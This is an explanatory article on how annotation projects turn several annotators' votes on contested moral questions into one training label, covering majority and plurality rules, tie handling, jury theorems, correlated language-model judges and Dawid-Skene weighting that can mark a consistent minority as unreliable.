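# Majority and plurality rules, ties and review flags in the labelling of contested value judgements

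## How several votes become one label

Data labelling, or annotation, is the work of attaching categories to texts, images or other material so that a machine-learning system can learn to assign the same categories. The people who do this work are called annotators, and each thing they label is called an item. An item might be a social media post, a short moral case, or a pair of chatbot answers from which the annotator must choose the better one. Projects often give the same item to several annotators, because one person may make a mistake or hold an unusual view, and eventually the annotators disagree. Most training procedures still take only one label per item, so someone has to choose a rule for turning the votes into a label and decide what to do with items for which the rule yields none.

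For many items, combining votes into one label is a technical matter. If three of five people see a bicycle in a blurred photograph, there either is one or there isn't, and the vote is a way of finding out. Other items concern what is right, acceptable or harmful, and informed people disagree about some of these because their values or thresholds differ. Labelling those disputed items requires contested normative judgements, and it is much less clear what a vote on them shows.

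### One item, five votes

Suppose a project asks five annotators whether a parent may read a teenager's private messages. They choose among four labels: acceptable, unacceptable, depends and cannot say. "Depends" is a verdict that the circumstances settle the matter, while "cannot say" means the annotator gives no verdict. Three possible splits of the votes are enough to make the common rules give different results.

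| Votes | Majority rule | Plurality rule | Unanimity rule | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1-1: three acceptable, one unacceptable, one depends | acceptable | acceptable | no label | 40 points |
| 2-1-1-1: two unacceptable, one acceptable, one depends, one cannot say | no label | unacceptable | no label | 20 points |
| 2-2-1: two acceptable, two unacceptable, one depends | no label | no label (tie) | no label | 0 points |

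A majority is more than half of the votes, so with five votes it takes three. A plurality is more votes than any other label received, whether or not that is more than half. When a label has a majority, both rules select it. They differ only on patterns like 2-1-1-1, where "unacceptable" has the most votes but three of the five annotators chose something else. In a 2-2-1 pattern, two labels tie for the most votes, so neither rule selects a label.

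An item is unresolved when the chosen rule yields no label for it, because of a tie or because no label reached the required share. Whether an item is unresolved therefore depends partly on the rule. The 2-1-1-1 item, for example, has a label under plurality but not under majority. McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021) point out in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* that no item can be unresolved with two labels and an odd number of voters. A third label or an even number of voters makes unresolved items possible.

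The margin is the leading label's share of the votes minus the runner-up's. It measures how close the vote was, not whether any label has a majority. Splits of 3-2 and 2-1-1-1 both have a margin of 20 points, but only the 3-2 split produces a majority.

Majority and unanimity rules differ only in the share of votes they require. Under the quota rule described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, an option wins if at least a fraction q of the voters choose it, where q is between 0 and 1. Setting q to 1 gives unanimity. Setting it to 0.5 gives a loose form of majority rule, in which exactly half the votes are enough and a 2-2 vote has two winners; the strict form requires more than half. A project can choose any quota, such as two thirds or four votes in five. Raising a quota that is already above one half can only add unresolved items.

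People sometimes call the plurality method "majority rule" by mistake, as Moravian University's *Definition 1.2.1 Plurality Method* notes, and the same usage appears in the literature on labelling. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes majority voting as taking the label that annotators chose most often, and uses "supermajority" for a requirement of more than half. McCluskey and colleagues discuss a case in which two workers say "red", one says "blue" and one says "yellow". They treat it as a dilemma because "red" does not exceed 50 per cent, but under Klie and colleagues' definition the label would be "red". A dataset's documentation can therefore state that its makers used "majority vote" without making clear how they handled items whose votes split 2-1-1-1.

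"Cannot say" also needs a counting convention. Suppose two annotators choose "acceptable", two choose "cannot say" and one chooses "unacceptable". If "cannot say" counts as a label, it ties with "acceptable". If it counts as an abstention, "acceptable" has a majority, with two of the three votes cast. Robert's Rules of Order's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to a widely used manual for meetings, defines a majority as more than half of the votes cast and does not count abstentions as votes. Where the rules require a majority of everyone present, however, it notes that abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Under that requirement, "acceptable" fails with two out of five. Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer such an option at all. *The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) reports both the view that "don't know" lets people avoid thinking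 and the view that having no opinion is a valid answer which a forced choice would falsify.

Finally, the project must decide what to store. A hard label records only the winner, which is "acceptable" for the 3-1-1 vote. A soft label records the vote shares (0.6 acceptable, 0.2 unacceptable, 0.2 depends) for use in training. Annotator-level data record each person's vote, so researchers can check whether the annotator who voted "unacceptable" on this item also did so on the next forty items about privacy. A gold label is the single label that a dataset treats as correct, though some researchers reserve "gold" for labels from experts and call the winner of a vote "silver".

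### What can happen to an unresolved item

Suppose the vote on the teenager's messages came out 2-2-1. The project still has to handle the item, and it has roughly six options.

- Draw a label at random. McCluskey and colleagues describe an even draw among the labels that somebody chose, or a draw that follows the votes. On the 2-2-1 item the even draw gives "depends" one chance in three, and the weighted draw one in five. The project loses no items this way but adds noise to its labels.

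- Fall back on a default label. A cautious team might decide beforehand that "unacceptable" wins every tie. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of 21 language models to check labels for products in online shops, has a more elaborate fixed rule: the tie goes to the label that the most accurate of the tied judges supports. That requires some items with known answers on which to measure accuracy, and the question about the messages supplies none.

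- Get an extra vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sends a tied item to a third or fifth annotator. In the 2-2-1 case a sixth vote may break the tie, but it cannot produce a majority, because three votes out of six is only half. Instead of a newcomer, the project can ask the original annotators to reconsider, in which case, McCluskey and colleagues caution, it must take care not to lead them.

- Ask an expert. Settling one final label after annotators have disagreed is called adjudication. In *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, a designated adjudicator settles the ties by applying the written guidelines. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutoring systems, a senior researcher decides when three workers give three different labels. On the messages a lawyer could state the law and a psychologist could describe the likely effects on the child.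 Neither has any special standing on how much privacy a fifteen-year-old deserves.

- Remove the item. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), on texts that favour or oppose some target, excludes cases of irreconcilable ambiguity, partly so that hard cases do not drag down the measured agreement. The remaining data then look more settled than the material they came from.

- Keep it as contested. The dataset records that the annotators split, in a note or in the vote shares themselves. *SafeTutors* does a version of this for questions that are valid but could belong to more than one category: they stay in the set with a mark in the metadata.

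Annotators can also talk until they agree, and a project can weight votes by each annotator's reliability. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers on language technology report their labelling, has a category for each of these methods.

A review flag sends an item to a further step, or records it as contested, instead of accepting the vote. It selects items for some of the six options but is not itself one of them. A project may flag a 3-1-1 item as well as a tied one, so deciding which items to flag is a separate design problem.

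### Three causes behind one split

The 2-2-1 vote could have several causes. One annotator may have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong box when tired, and would take the vote back on seeing it again. The item may be unclear, because "May a parent read" could ask about the law or about morals, and the item doesn't say whether the teenager is thirteen or seventeen or whether the parent has any reason to fear for the child's safety. Or the annotators may have different values. All five may have understood the question in the same way and pictured the same family, but weighed privacy differently against a parent's duty to protect.

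Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, split unclear cases into ambiguity, where the instructions are too incomplete to determine the label, and impossibility, where the item itself lacks the necessary information. They also add identity, for labels from the wrong kind of annotator, as when a language model answers in place of the people whose preferences the project meant to collect. Sorting the causes matters because the remedies differ. Annotators who make mistakes need feedback or retraining, vague instructions need rewriting, and items with missing information need repair or removal.

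For differences of values, though, Harvey and colleagues list the same remedies as for ambiguity, namely improving the instructions and refining the labels. If the guidelines state that reading the messages is acceptable whenever the parent suspects danger, the five annotators will probably agree. But then whoever wrote the guidelines has answered the moral question, and the annotators have only applied that answer. That may be a good way to run a project, but it doesn't show what the annotators themselves think.

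Annotators can vote differently without disagreeing. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, annotators review their differing answers and classify each difference. The categories include errors, subjective differences and answers that are correct at the same time. On the messages item, one person might vote "acceptable" with a worried parent in mind, and another might vote "depends" because not every parent has grounds for worry. The two may hold the same view.

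Vote counts alone do not show why annotators disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up example in which two annotators judge on two occasions whether some remarks are offensive, and each later reviews their own labels and affirms or rejects them.

| Remark | First occasion | Second occasion | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're being ridiculous." | offensive / not | offensive / not | different thresholds; both stand by their labels |
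| "Oh, that's just perfect." | offensive / not | not / offensive | unclear remark; neither can settle on a reading |
| "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | not / offensive | not / not | passing slip by the second annotator |
| "Whatever you say, boss." | offensive / not | offensive / not | second annotator regularly misses sarcasm |

On the first occasion, the two annotators disagree on every remark. A project that stopped there, as most do, would have four identical one-to-one counts with four different explanations. The second occasion separates the slip and the unclear remark from the other two. Only the later review separates the first remark from the last, since a person who always misses sarcasm is as consistent as a person with a higher threshold. In that review, the second annotator stands by the label on "You're being ridiculous" but rejects the one on "Whatever you say,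 boss", because sarcasm is offensive by that annotator's own standard.

Chew and colleagues model the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as a function f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ). Here μⱼ is the shared understanding of the item, and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable departure from it, through which their values affect the label. The term βⱼ represents the item's ambiguity, ρᵢ the annotator's general habits, such as carelessness or strictness, and σᵢⱼₜ chance effects on that occasion. A vote count adds up the annotators' labels from a single occasion without recording who gave which, so no calculation on the totals can recover the separate terms.

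To find the cause of a disagreement, a project needs more than vote totals: repeated labels, written reasons, a chance for annotators to review their own votes, or at least a record of how each person voted. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), on arguments with an unstated premise, uses such a record in its proposal for evaluating models, on the grounds that a vote out of character for an annotator is more likely to be an inconsistency than a real difference of view. Agreement is no safer to interpret than disagreement, since all five annotators could vote "acceptable" because they all took "may" to mean "is legally allowed to".

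### Where the labels go

The simplest use is to train a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to predict the label of new ones. A safety filter is often a classifier placed between a user and a chatbot to block requests or answers it scores as harmful. If the item about the messages enters its training data as "unacceptable", the filter becomes slightly more likely to block a father who asks how to see his daughter's chats.

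To train a reward model, developers show annotators two answers to the same request and ask them to mark the better one. The model learns to give preferred answers higher scores, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If one answer tells a parent how to install monitoring software and the other suggests talking to the daughter first, the annotators are voting on whether the parent has a right to look, however the instructions describe the task. Eckman and colleagues treat this feedback as a kind of labelling and say it may be closer to an opinion survey than labelling usually is.

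A survey that found 40 per cent for, 40 per cent against and 20 per cent for "depends" would only need to report those figures. The makers of a training set, however, want a model that predicts labels for items nobody has voted on, and if they use hard labels, they must give one verdict for this family and all the families like it.

A single label for a factual item is justified as an estimate of the correct answer, and one can work out when a vote estimates that answer well. Much of what researchers know about voting rules, tie-breaking and expert review comes from factual tasks, where they could check the result against an answer key. The teenager's messages have no key that all sides accept. Before applying a finding from factual labelling to an item like this, one has to show that the finding doesn't depend on having a key.

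## What mathematics says about majorities, pluralities and ties

People defend majority rule on two grounds: a majority is more likely than one person to find the correct answer, and counting every vote equally is a fair way to decide. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, call people who rely on the first ground epistemic democrats and people who rely on the second procedural democrats. Epistemic democrats think the right outcome exists before anyone votes, while procedural democrats think an outcome is right because a proper procedure produced it. Both camps recommend majority rule when there are only two options, so it is easy to use it without deciding which ground one is relying on. The choice matters for a contested value judgement, because the first ground requires that a correct answer exists and the second requires that the voters have a claim to a say.

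### Voting to find the correct answer

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first version of what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly, and that voters are independent, meaning that learning whether one of them is right gives no information about whether the others are. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority of an odd-sized group is right rises as the group grows, and it approaches 1.

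If three voters each have a 0.60 chance of being right, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. Their majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. This rises to 0.683 with five voters and, in List and Goodin's table, to 0.753 with eleven and 0.926 with 51, so most of the improvement comes at panel sizes that few labelling projects could pay for.

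Majority voting can also reduce accuracy. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three is right with probability 0.352, and among five with probability 0.317. Goodin points out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, the theorem's logic implies an average competence of either 0.60 or 0.40, and somebody still has to decide which. The vote count can't settle that without an answer key.

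List and Goodin extended the theorem to plurality voting over several options. Each voter must be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, but can still be wrong more often than right. The correct option is then more likely than any other to be the plurality winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as voters are added. This follows from the law of large numbers. If each voter has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the correct label and a 30 per cent chance of choosing each of two wrong ones, the shares in a very large vote will be close to 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

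With those same probabilities, a panel of only five annotators returns the correct label 31.7 per cent of the time, a wrong label 32.6 per cent and a tie 35.6 per cent. The correct label is still the most likely winner, since each wrong one wins only 16.3 per cent of the time. But a project that discarded its ties would have the wrong label on slightly more than half of the items it kept. Choosing at random between the tied labels raises the share of correct labels to 44.7 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a single annotator. Even a large crowd does poorly when voters barely favour the correct option. List and Goodin give that option a 0.489 chance of winning outright among 1,001 voters with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

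### Nine judges and the independence condition

Voters can fail the independence condition even if they never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and distractions. Annotators on one project read the same instructions and worked examples, so a misleading example can mislead all of them. McCluskey and colleagues describe the smallest case, in which two inaccurate workers make the same mistakes and so regularly outvote one accurate worker.

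For a single item with its wording and instructions held fixed, the remaining errors may be independent. But the competence condition may then fail, because some items mislead most people, and on those items the typical annotator is right less than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and sets out a weaker theorem that allows for it. Suppose annotators are right 70 per cent of the time on four fifths of the items and 30 per cent on the remaining fifth, which gives an average accuracy of 62 per cent. Panels of five would get about 70 per cent of the items right. Very large panels would get 80 per cent right and improve no further, because they would almost certainly get the misleading fifth wrong.

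Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the errors of a panel of nine language models from seven developers fall short of independence. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli drew 1,000 items from a dataset with 100 human labels for each, and treated the label that most of the humans chose as correct.

To convert correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

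n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if φ is 0 and as one if φ is 1. The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and its best single member on 71.8 per cent. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score only to 72.2 per cent. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same error patterns who voted independently within each of three bands of difficulty, and they were right about 94 per cent of the time. The nine real judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Asking the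 models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

Some of this shortfall may not be error. The answer key was a human vote, and Kohli concedes that on closely divided items the winning label may be a plurality preference rather than a correct answer. All nine judges missed the human label on 51 items, and on 22 of these no label had the support of half the humans. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of the humans agreed.

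A second task, also with a fixed answer key, asked the judges to choose the better of two model responses, and their nine votes carried as much information as 2.0 independent votes. Human annotators were closer to independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between four and six independent ones, assuming that the annotators are interchangeable. A 9-0 vote is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, even on tasks like these two, which have correct answers and are not value judgements.

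### When there is no answer key

Some critics reject jury theorems for moral questions because they doubt that there are moral facts for a vote to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a standard a society has constructed for itself would be enough, provided it exists before the vote and doesn't depend on who votes or how the votes are counted.

Written guidelines can provide a standard for judging whether labels are correct. If a rule allows reading the messages when there are signs of danger, annotators can be right or wrong about whether a given case shows such signs, and five careful readers will probably do better than one. Condorcet's theorem supports using their majority vote to answer that question, but it doesn't support the rule itself.

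A project could instead define the correct label as the one most people in some population would choose. If that population divides 60 to 40, an annotator picked from it at random has a 0.6 chance of giving the "correct" label, and the figures of 0.648 for three voters and 0.683 for five still apply. The vote is then an opinion poll, which can show what most people think about reading a child's messages but gives no reason to believe they are right. What most people think may be what the project wants to know.

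In other jury theorems, the correct answer can differ from voter to voter; it may be, for instance, the option that best serves that voter's own interests. The collectively correct option is then the one that is correct for most voters. One objection is that this standard ignores how much each person has at stake. For example, a teenager whose private life is about to be exposed counts no more than an uncle who mildly prefers openness.

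If the annotators differ only in how they weigh privacy and the project set no standard beforehand, "each voter's probability of being correct" has no meaning. More votes will then give a better picture of opinion, but they cannot make the labels more accurate.

### Voting as an equal say

The fairness argument doesn't depend on there being a correct answer. Its best-known mathematical support is *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952). In the set-up, as presented in *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009), each voter prefers option x, prefers option y or is indifferent, and the group's result takes one of the same three forms. Simple majority decision returns the option that more voters prefer, or indifference when the numbers are equal.

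May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. It gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes, with indifference allowed as a result. It treats voters alike, so swapping two people's votes changes nothing (anonymity). It treats the options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality). If the group is indifferent or already favours x, and one voter moves towards x, x wins (positive responsiveness).

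May's rule leaves ties unresolved, and each of the usual ways to break them gives up one of May's conditions. If "unacceptable" wins every tie, the rule is no longer neutral between the labels. If a senior researcher has the casting vote, or annotators are weighted by their estimated reliability, it is no longer anonymous. A random draw treats the tied labels alike, but the votes no longer determine the result. Requiring four votes out of five gives up positive responsiveness, because a panel split 2-2 with one person indifferent can gain a vote for one side and still return no label. A project may have good reasons for any of these choices. In a safety filter, for example, caution may justify preferring "unacceptable", even though this treats the two answers unequally.

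May's theorem covers only two options. Goodin and List (2006), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, extended it to several options and found that plurality is the only rule that meets May's conditions when each voter casts a single vote. They also identified a setting with more information from each voter in which a similar argument favours approval voting, where people may mark every option they approve of. The argument for plurality therefore applies to annotation forms that accept only one label, but not to forms that let annotators tick both "acceptable" and "depends".

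A more serious problem is that annotators are not an electorate. May's conditions concern equality among the people who vote, whoever they are, so five childless men from the same town could vote on the teenager's messages and meet every condition. List and Goodin note that procedural democrats in a broader sense also ask for a wide franchise, public rules, discussion beforehand and a hearing for those affected. Labelling projects seldom provide these. A father whose request the filter blocks didn't choose the annotators, and neither did his daughter. A representative panel would answer part of this objection, but its members would still have no mandate to decide for anyone else. Equal votes within an ordinary annotation panel are fair to the annotators, but it is hard to see why anyone else should feel bound by the result.

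### How often panels tie

It helps to know how often a voting rule will fail to give a label. Suppose there are three labels and each annotator independently chooses one at random, with equal probability. Three annotators can vote in 27 ways, and in six of these all three choose differently, so they tie 22 per cent of the time. Five annotators can vote in 243 ways, and in 90 of these they split 2-2-1, so they tie 37 per cent of the time.

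| Annotators | Some label has a majority | Plurality winner without a majority | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| 4 | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| 5 | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| 6 | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| 7 | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| 9 | 43% | 38% | 18% |

Ties are more common here with five annotators than with three. Four annotators tie no more often than three, but they often split 2-1-1, the smallest pattern in which one label has a plurality but not a majority. With three labels, panels of three or five never produce such a pattern, so a project that uses them can say "majority" when it means "plurality" without changing any labels. With six annotators, the same mistake would change the result for about half of the items.

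Adding a label has a similar effect. If each of five annotators is equally likely to choose "acceptable", "unacceptable", "depends" or "cannot say", they tie 2-2-1 on 35 per cent of items and split 2-1-1-1 on another 23 per cent. Majority rule would leave 59 per cent of items unresolved, and plurality rule 35 per cent.

The assumption that all labels are equally popular is extreme. If 60 per cent of people favour one label, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent the third, panels of three tie on 11 per cent of items and panels of five on 15 per cent. Correlated votes can make ties even rarer. Nine judges choosing evenly among three labels would tie on 18 per cent of items, but Kohli's nine models tied on only 11 of 1,000 items, four of them 3-3-3 and seven 4-4-1. On a second dataset with three labels, they tied on four of 1,000. On the first dataset, the panel disagreed with the human label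 on 28 per cent of items, so a low tie rate is not evidence that the labels are correct.

Across the three datasets Kohli sampled with 100 human labels per item, the human answer key also had exact ties for first place on 28 of 3,000 items, including splits of 49-49-2. The order in which a piece of software happened to store the counts determined which tied label was treated as correct. Kohli calls this an undocumented artefact. Switching all 28 items to the other label changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, so the ties made little difference to the study.

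With two labels, an odd panel never ties, but its members can still disagree. If opinion is evenly divided, five annotators split 3-2 on 62.5 per cent of items and agree unanimously on about 6 per cent. A dataset that uses two labels and an odd panel will therefore have a label for every item, however divided the annotators were.

### Five people standing in for a population

Suppose 55 per cent of the adults in a country think the parent may read the messages and 45 per cent think not. A project asks five of these adults, picked at random. The panel returns the minority view whenever at least three of the five hold it. The chance of exactly three is 27.6 per cent, of four 11.3 per cent and of five 1.8 per cent, so the panel returns the minority view about 41 per cent of the time. A single annotator would return it 45 per cent of the time, so adding four more lowers the chance by only about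 four percentage points.

None of the five people has made a mistake, so better training would not help. A larger panel would help, but only slowly. The chance of returning the minority view is 37 per cent with eleven people and about 16 per cent with 101, and getting it below 5 per cent takes roughly 270 people for this one item. Small panels are much more dependable when opinion is lopsided. If the population divides 80 to 20, a panel of five returns the minority view only 6 per cent of the time.

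The label on a closely divided item therefore depends a good deal on who the project happened to ask. If a second panel of five judged the same 55-45 item, its label would differ from the first panel's 48 per cent of the time. Panels of five are unanimous on such an item in about 7 per cent of draws, and more than a quarter of those unanimous panels choose the minority view.

All these figures depend on annotators being drawn at random from the population whose opinion the labels are meant to represent. If the annotators come from a different population, a larger panel will only give a more precise estimate of that population's opinion.

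### How the list of labels can decide the vote

The plurality result also depends on how finely the project divides the possible answers. Suppose 60 per cent of people object to reading the messages and 40 per cent find it acceptable. If the labels are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a majority of 51 people picked at random will choose "unacceptable" with probability 0.926. The project then replaces "unacceptable" with two more informative labels, "invades privacy" and "damages trust", and the objectors divide evenly between them, making the shares 40, 30 and 30 per cent. List and Goodin put the leading option's chance of winning outright with these shares and 51 voters at 0.666, so "acceptable" will probably win, although nobody has changed their mind. Its chance of winning rises with the number of voters.

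This is vote-splitting, as in elections where two similar candidates divide their supporters and a third wins. Their plurality theorem doesn't protect against it, because the theorem requires voters to favour the correct option over every other. If "unacceptable" was the correct answer, each of its two halves is now less popular than "acceptable". Majority rule is safer here. If two of five annotators vote "acceptable" and the other three give three different objections, plurality returns "acceptable", while majority rule returns no label, which at least shows that the item needs attention.

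Merging labels can change the result just as much, so whoever draws up the list of labels can settle a tie, perhaps without knowing it. In the 2-2-1 vote with one "depends", counting "depends" as a form of "acceptable" produces a 3-2 majority for "acceptable", while counting it as a form of "unacceptable" produces a 3-2 majority for "unacceptable".

A project can reduce the problem by asking whether the act is acceptable before asking for the objection. It can also ask annotators to rank the labels. If objectors rank both objections above "acceptable", each objection beats "acceptable" by 60 to 40 head-to-head. List and Goodin found that the common voting rules, several of which use full rankings, performed almost equally well in large groups. But they assumed that voters' second choices followed the general popularity of the remaining options, so someone who chose one objection would often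 have ranked "acceptable" second. That assumption poorly describes people choosing among similar labels, so the finding doesn't extend to this case.

### Majorities that contradict one another

Even a panel that never ties can produce labels that contradict each other. Suppose that, under the guidelines, it is unacceptable for the parent to read the teenager's messages exactly when the teenager is old enough to have a claim to privacy and the parent has no good reason to fear for the teenager's safety. Three annotators judge both conditions and give a verdict.

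| | Old enough for privacy | No good reason for fear | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | yes | yes | yes |
| Second annotator | yes | no | no |
| Third annotator | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each annotator has followed the guidelines correctly, but the majorities break them by accepting both conditions and rejecting the verdict that follows. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because a panel of judges can produce the same pattern when it votes on the elements of a case. If each annotator were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the two conditions, about 9 per cent of panels of three would produce this pattern, and a check for ties would miss every case.

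The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to resolve this. A group can adopt the majority's verdict and ignore the votes on the conditions, or it can adopt the majority's view of each condition and derive the verdict from those. Here the first method gives "acceptable" and the second gives "unacceptable", which contradicts the verdict of two of the three annotators. Where there are correct answers, the better method is roughly the one that relies on the questions people are good at judging. If the dispute is about how old a child must be to have a claim to privacy, nobody can measure who is good at judging it, and the project has to decide whether it wants the panel's verdicts or its reasons. The verdicts could be enough for a filter that only blocks or allows requests. But a chatbot that must also explain itself, if trained on all three majorities, would learn to give two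 reasons against reading the messages and then approve of reading them.

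## Methods tested on the assumption that a correct label exists

Majority and plurality rules count every annotator equally. A project can instead give more weight to reliable annotators, pay for a third vote or an expert's decision, or drop the items in dispute. Researchers have compared these methods mainly by how often each one recovers a known correct label. How far each result applies to value judgements therefore depends on how much it relied on having such a label.

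### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The best-known way to weight annotators comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records even when the patients' true responses are unknown.

Their model assumes that every item has one true label, which is hidden, and that every annotator has a fixed table of error rates. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, call this table a confusion matrix. Suppose annotators are checking whether messages contain a threat. A cautious annotator might have this table:

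| True label | Votes "threat" | Votes "no threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 95% | 5% |
| No threat | 40% | 60% |

This annotator's two possible votes carry different weight. A vote for "threat" multiplies the odds of a threat by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, because the annotator often raises false alarms. A vote for "no threat" multiplies the odds against a threat by 0.60/0.05, or 12. A plain vote count would give both votes equal weight.

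If the project knew the tables, it could work out the labels, and if it knew the labels, it could work out the tables. It knows neither, so the method estimates them in turn, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Give every item a provisional label, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with the provisional labels to estimate that annotator's table, and note how common each label is.
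3. Use the tables to calculate how probable each label is for each item.
4. Recalculate the tables, counting each item in proportion to those probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The calculation in step 3 is:

P(item i has label k) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, yᵢⱼ is annotator j's vote on item i, and θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) is the probability that this annotator casts that vote when the true label is k. Multiplying the terms assumes that annotators make errors independently given the true label.

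With four labels, the full model estimates twelve separate numbers per annotator, and Li and Yu warn that it often overfits small datasets. The simplest version gives each annotator a single accuracy figure, which is enough to show how one reliable annotator can outweigh two unreliable ones.

Three annotators label a hypothetical set of 100 messages, half of them threats. The first annotator is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two are each right 60 per cent of the time. On average, all three will agree on 34 messages, the other two will outvote the first annotator on 18, and each of the others will be outvoted on 24. The majority will be right on 79.

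EM starts from those majority labels. The first annotator matches them on 82 messages and the others on 76 each, so at first the three look similar. On the 18 messages where the first annotator was outvoted, the first round gives that annotator's label only a 31 per cent chance of being correct. This figure passes 50 per cent in the sixth round, and the accuracy estimates eventually settle at 90, 60 and 60 per cent. The calculation for one of the 18 messages is then:

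- first annotator's label: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- the other two annotators' label: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The first annotator's label now has an 80 per cent chance of being correct. The method uses the first annotator's label for every message and gets 90 right instead of 79. It identifies the reliable annotator without an answer key, using only patterns of agreement. The first annotator agrees with each of the others on 58 messages, while those two agree with each other on only 52.

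Simulations with known answers show similar gains. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), simulated annotators, some of them adversarial, labelled the names of shop products. Dawid and Skene's model was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. A simpler scheme, which weighted annotators by their agreement with the consensus, did little better than majority voting. With three annotators per item, it failed to identify the adversarial ones, probably because each annotator's own label made up a third of the consensus they were judged against.

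According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for fitting these models, EM often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If it estimates that an annotator never votes "threat" on a harmless message, a single "threat" vote from that person settles the label, however the others vote. One remedy is to start from prior assumptions that rule out such extremes. Another is to include items with known answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set of videos with sound, fixes the labels of a trusted subset and uses them to set each annotator's starting error rates. This second remedy isn't available for contested value questions, which have no items with known answers.

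### A consistent minority looks unreliable

Suppose five annotators label 100 items about parental monitoring as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Three put the child's safety first and two put privacy first, and all five apply their own view consistently. The two groups agree on 60 items and differ on 40.

The majority labels match the three safety-minded annotators on all 100 items and the two privacy-minded annotators on 60, so from the first round the model estimates that the privacy-minded pair are 60 per cent accurate. More rounds don't raise this estimate, because the other three keep agreeing with one another. If the project had recruited three privacy-minded people and two safety-minded ones, the same calculation would have rated the safety-minded pair unreliable.

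The low rating then affects other items. Suppose occasional slips lower the estimated accuracy of the three to 95 per cent, and on a new item one of them joins the two privacy-minded annotators in voting "unacceptable". A plain majority vote returns "unacceptable" by three votes to two, but the model puts the probability that "acceptable" is correct at 89 per cent.

The full table of error rates would show more precisely that the two annotators often call acceptable things unacceptable, but it would still count this as error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for handling disagreement, describes the whole family of models as assuming one hidden label per item and treating disagreement as noise. Some versions also estimate how difficult each item is. In GLAD, one such version described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the chance of a correct label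 is 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is the item's easiness. The model would give an evenly contested item a β near zero, treating it as too hard for able annotators, although they may have found it easy and reached different verdicts.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80 per cent in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority group. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five votes. On "divisive" items, each group had its own true label. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three related methods remained accurate for the majority group, but recovered the minority's labels less often as the share of divisive items rose. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a method that returns one label can't match both groups on a divisive item.

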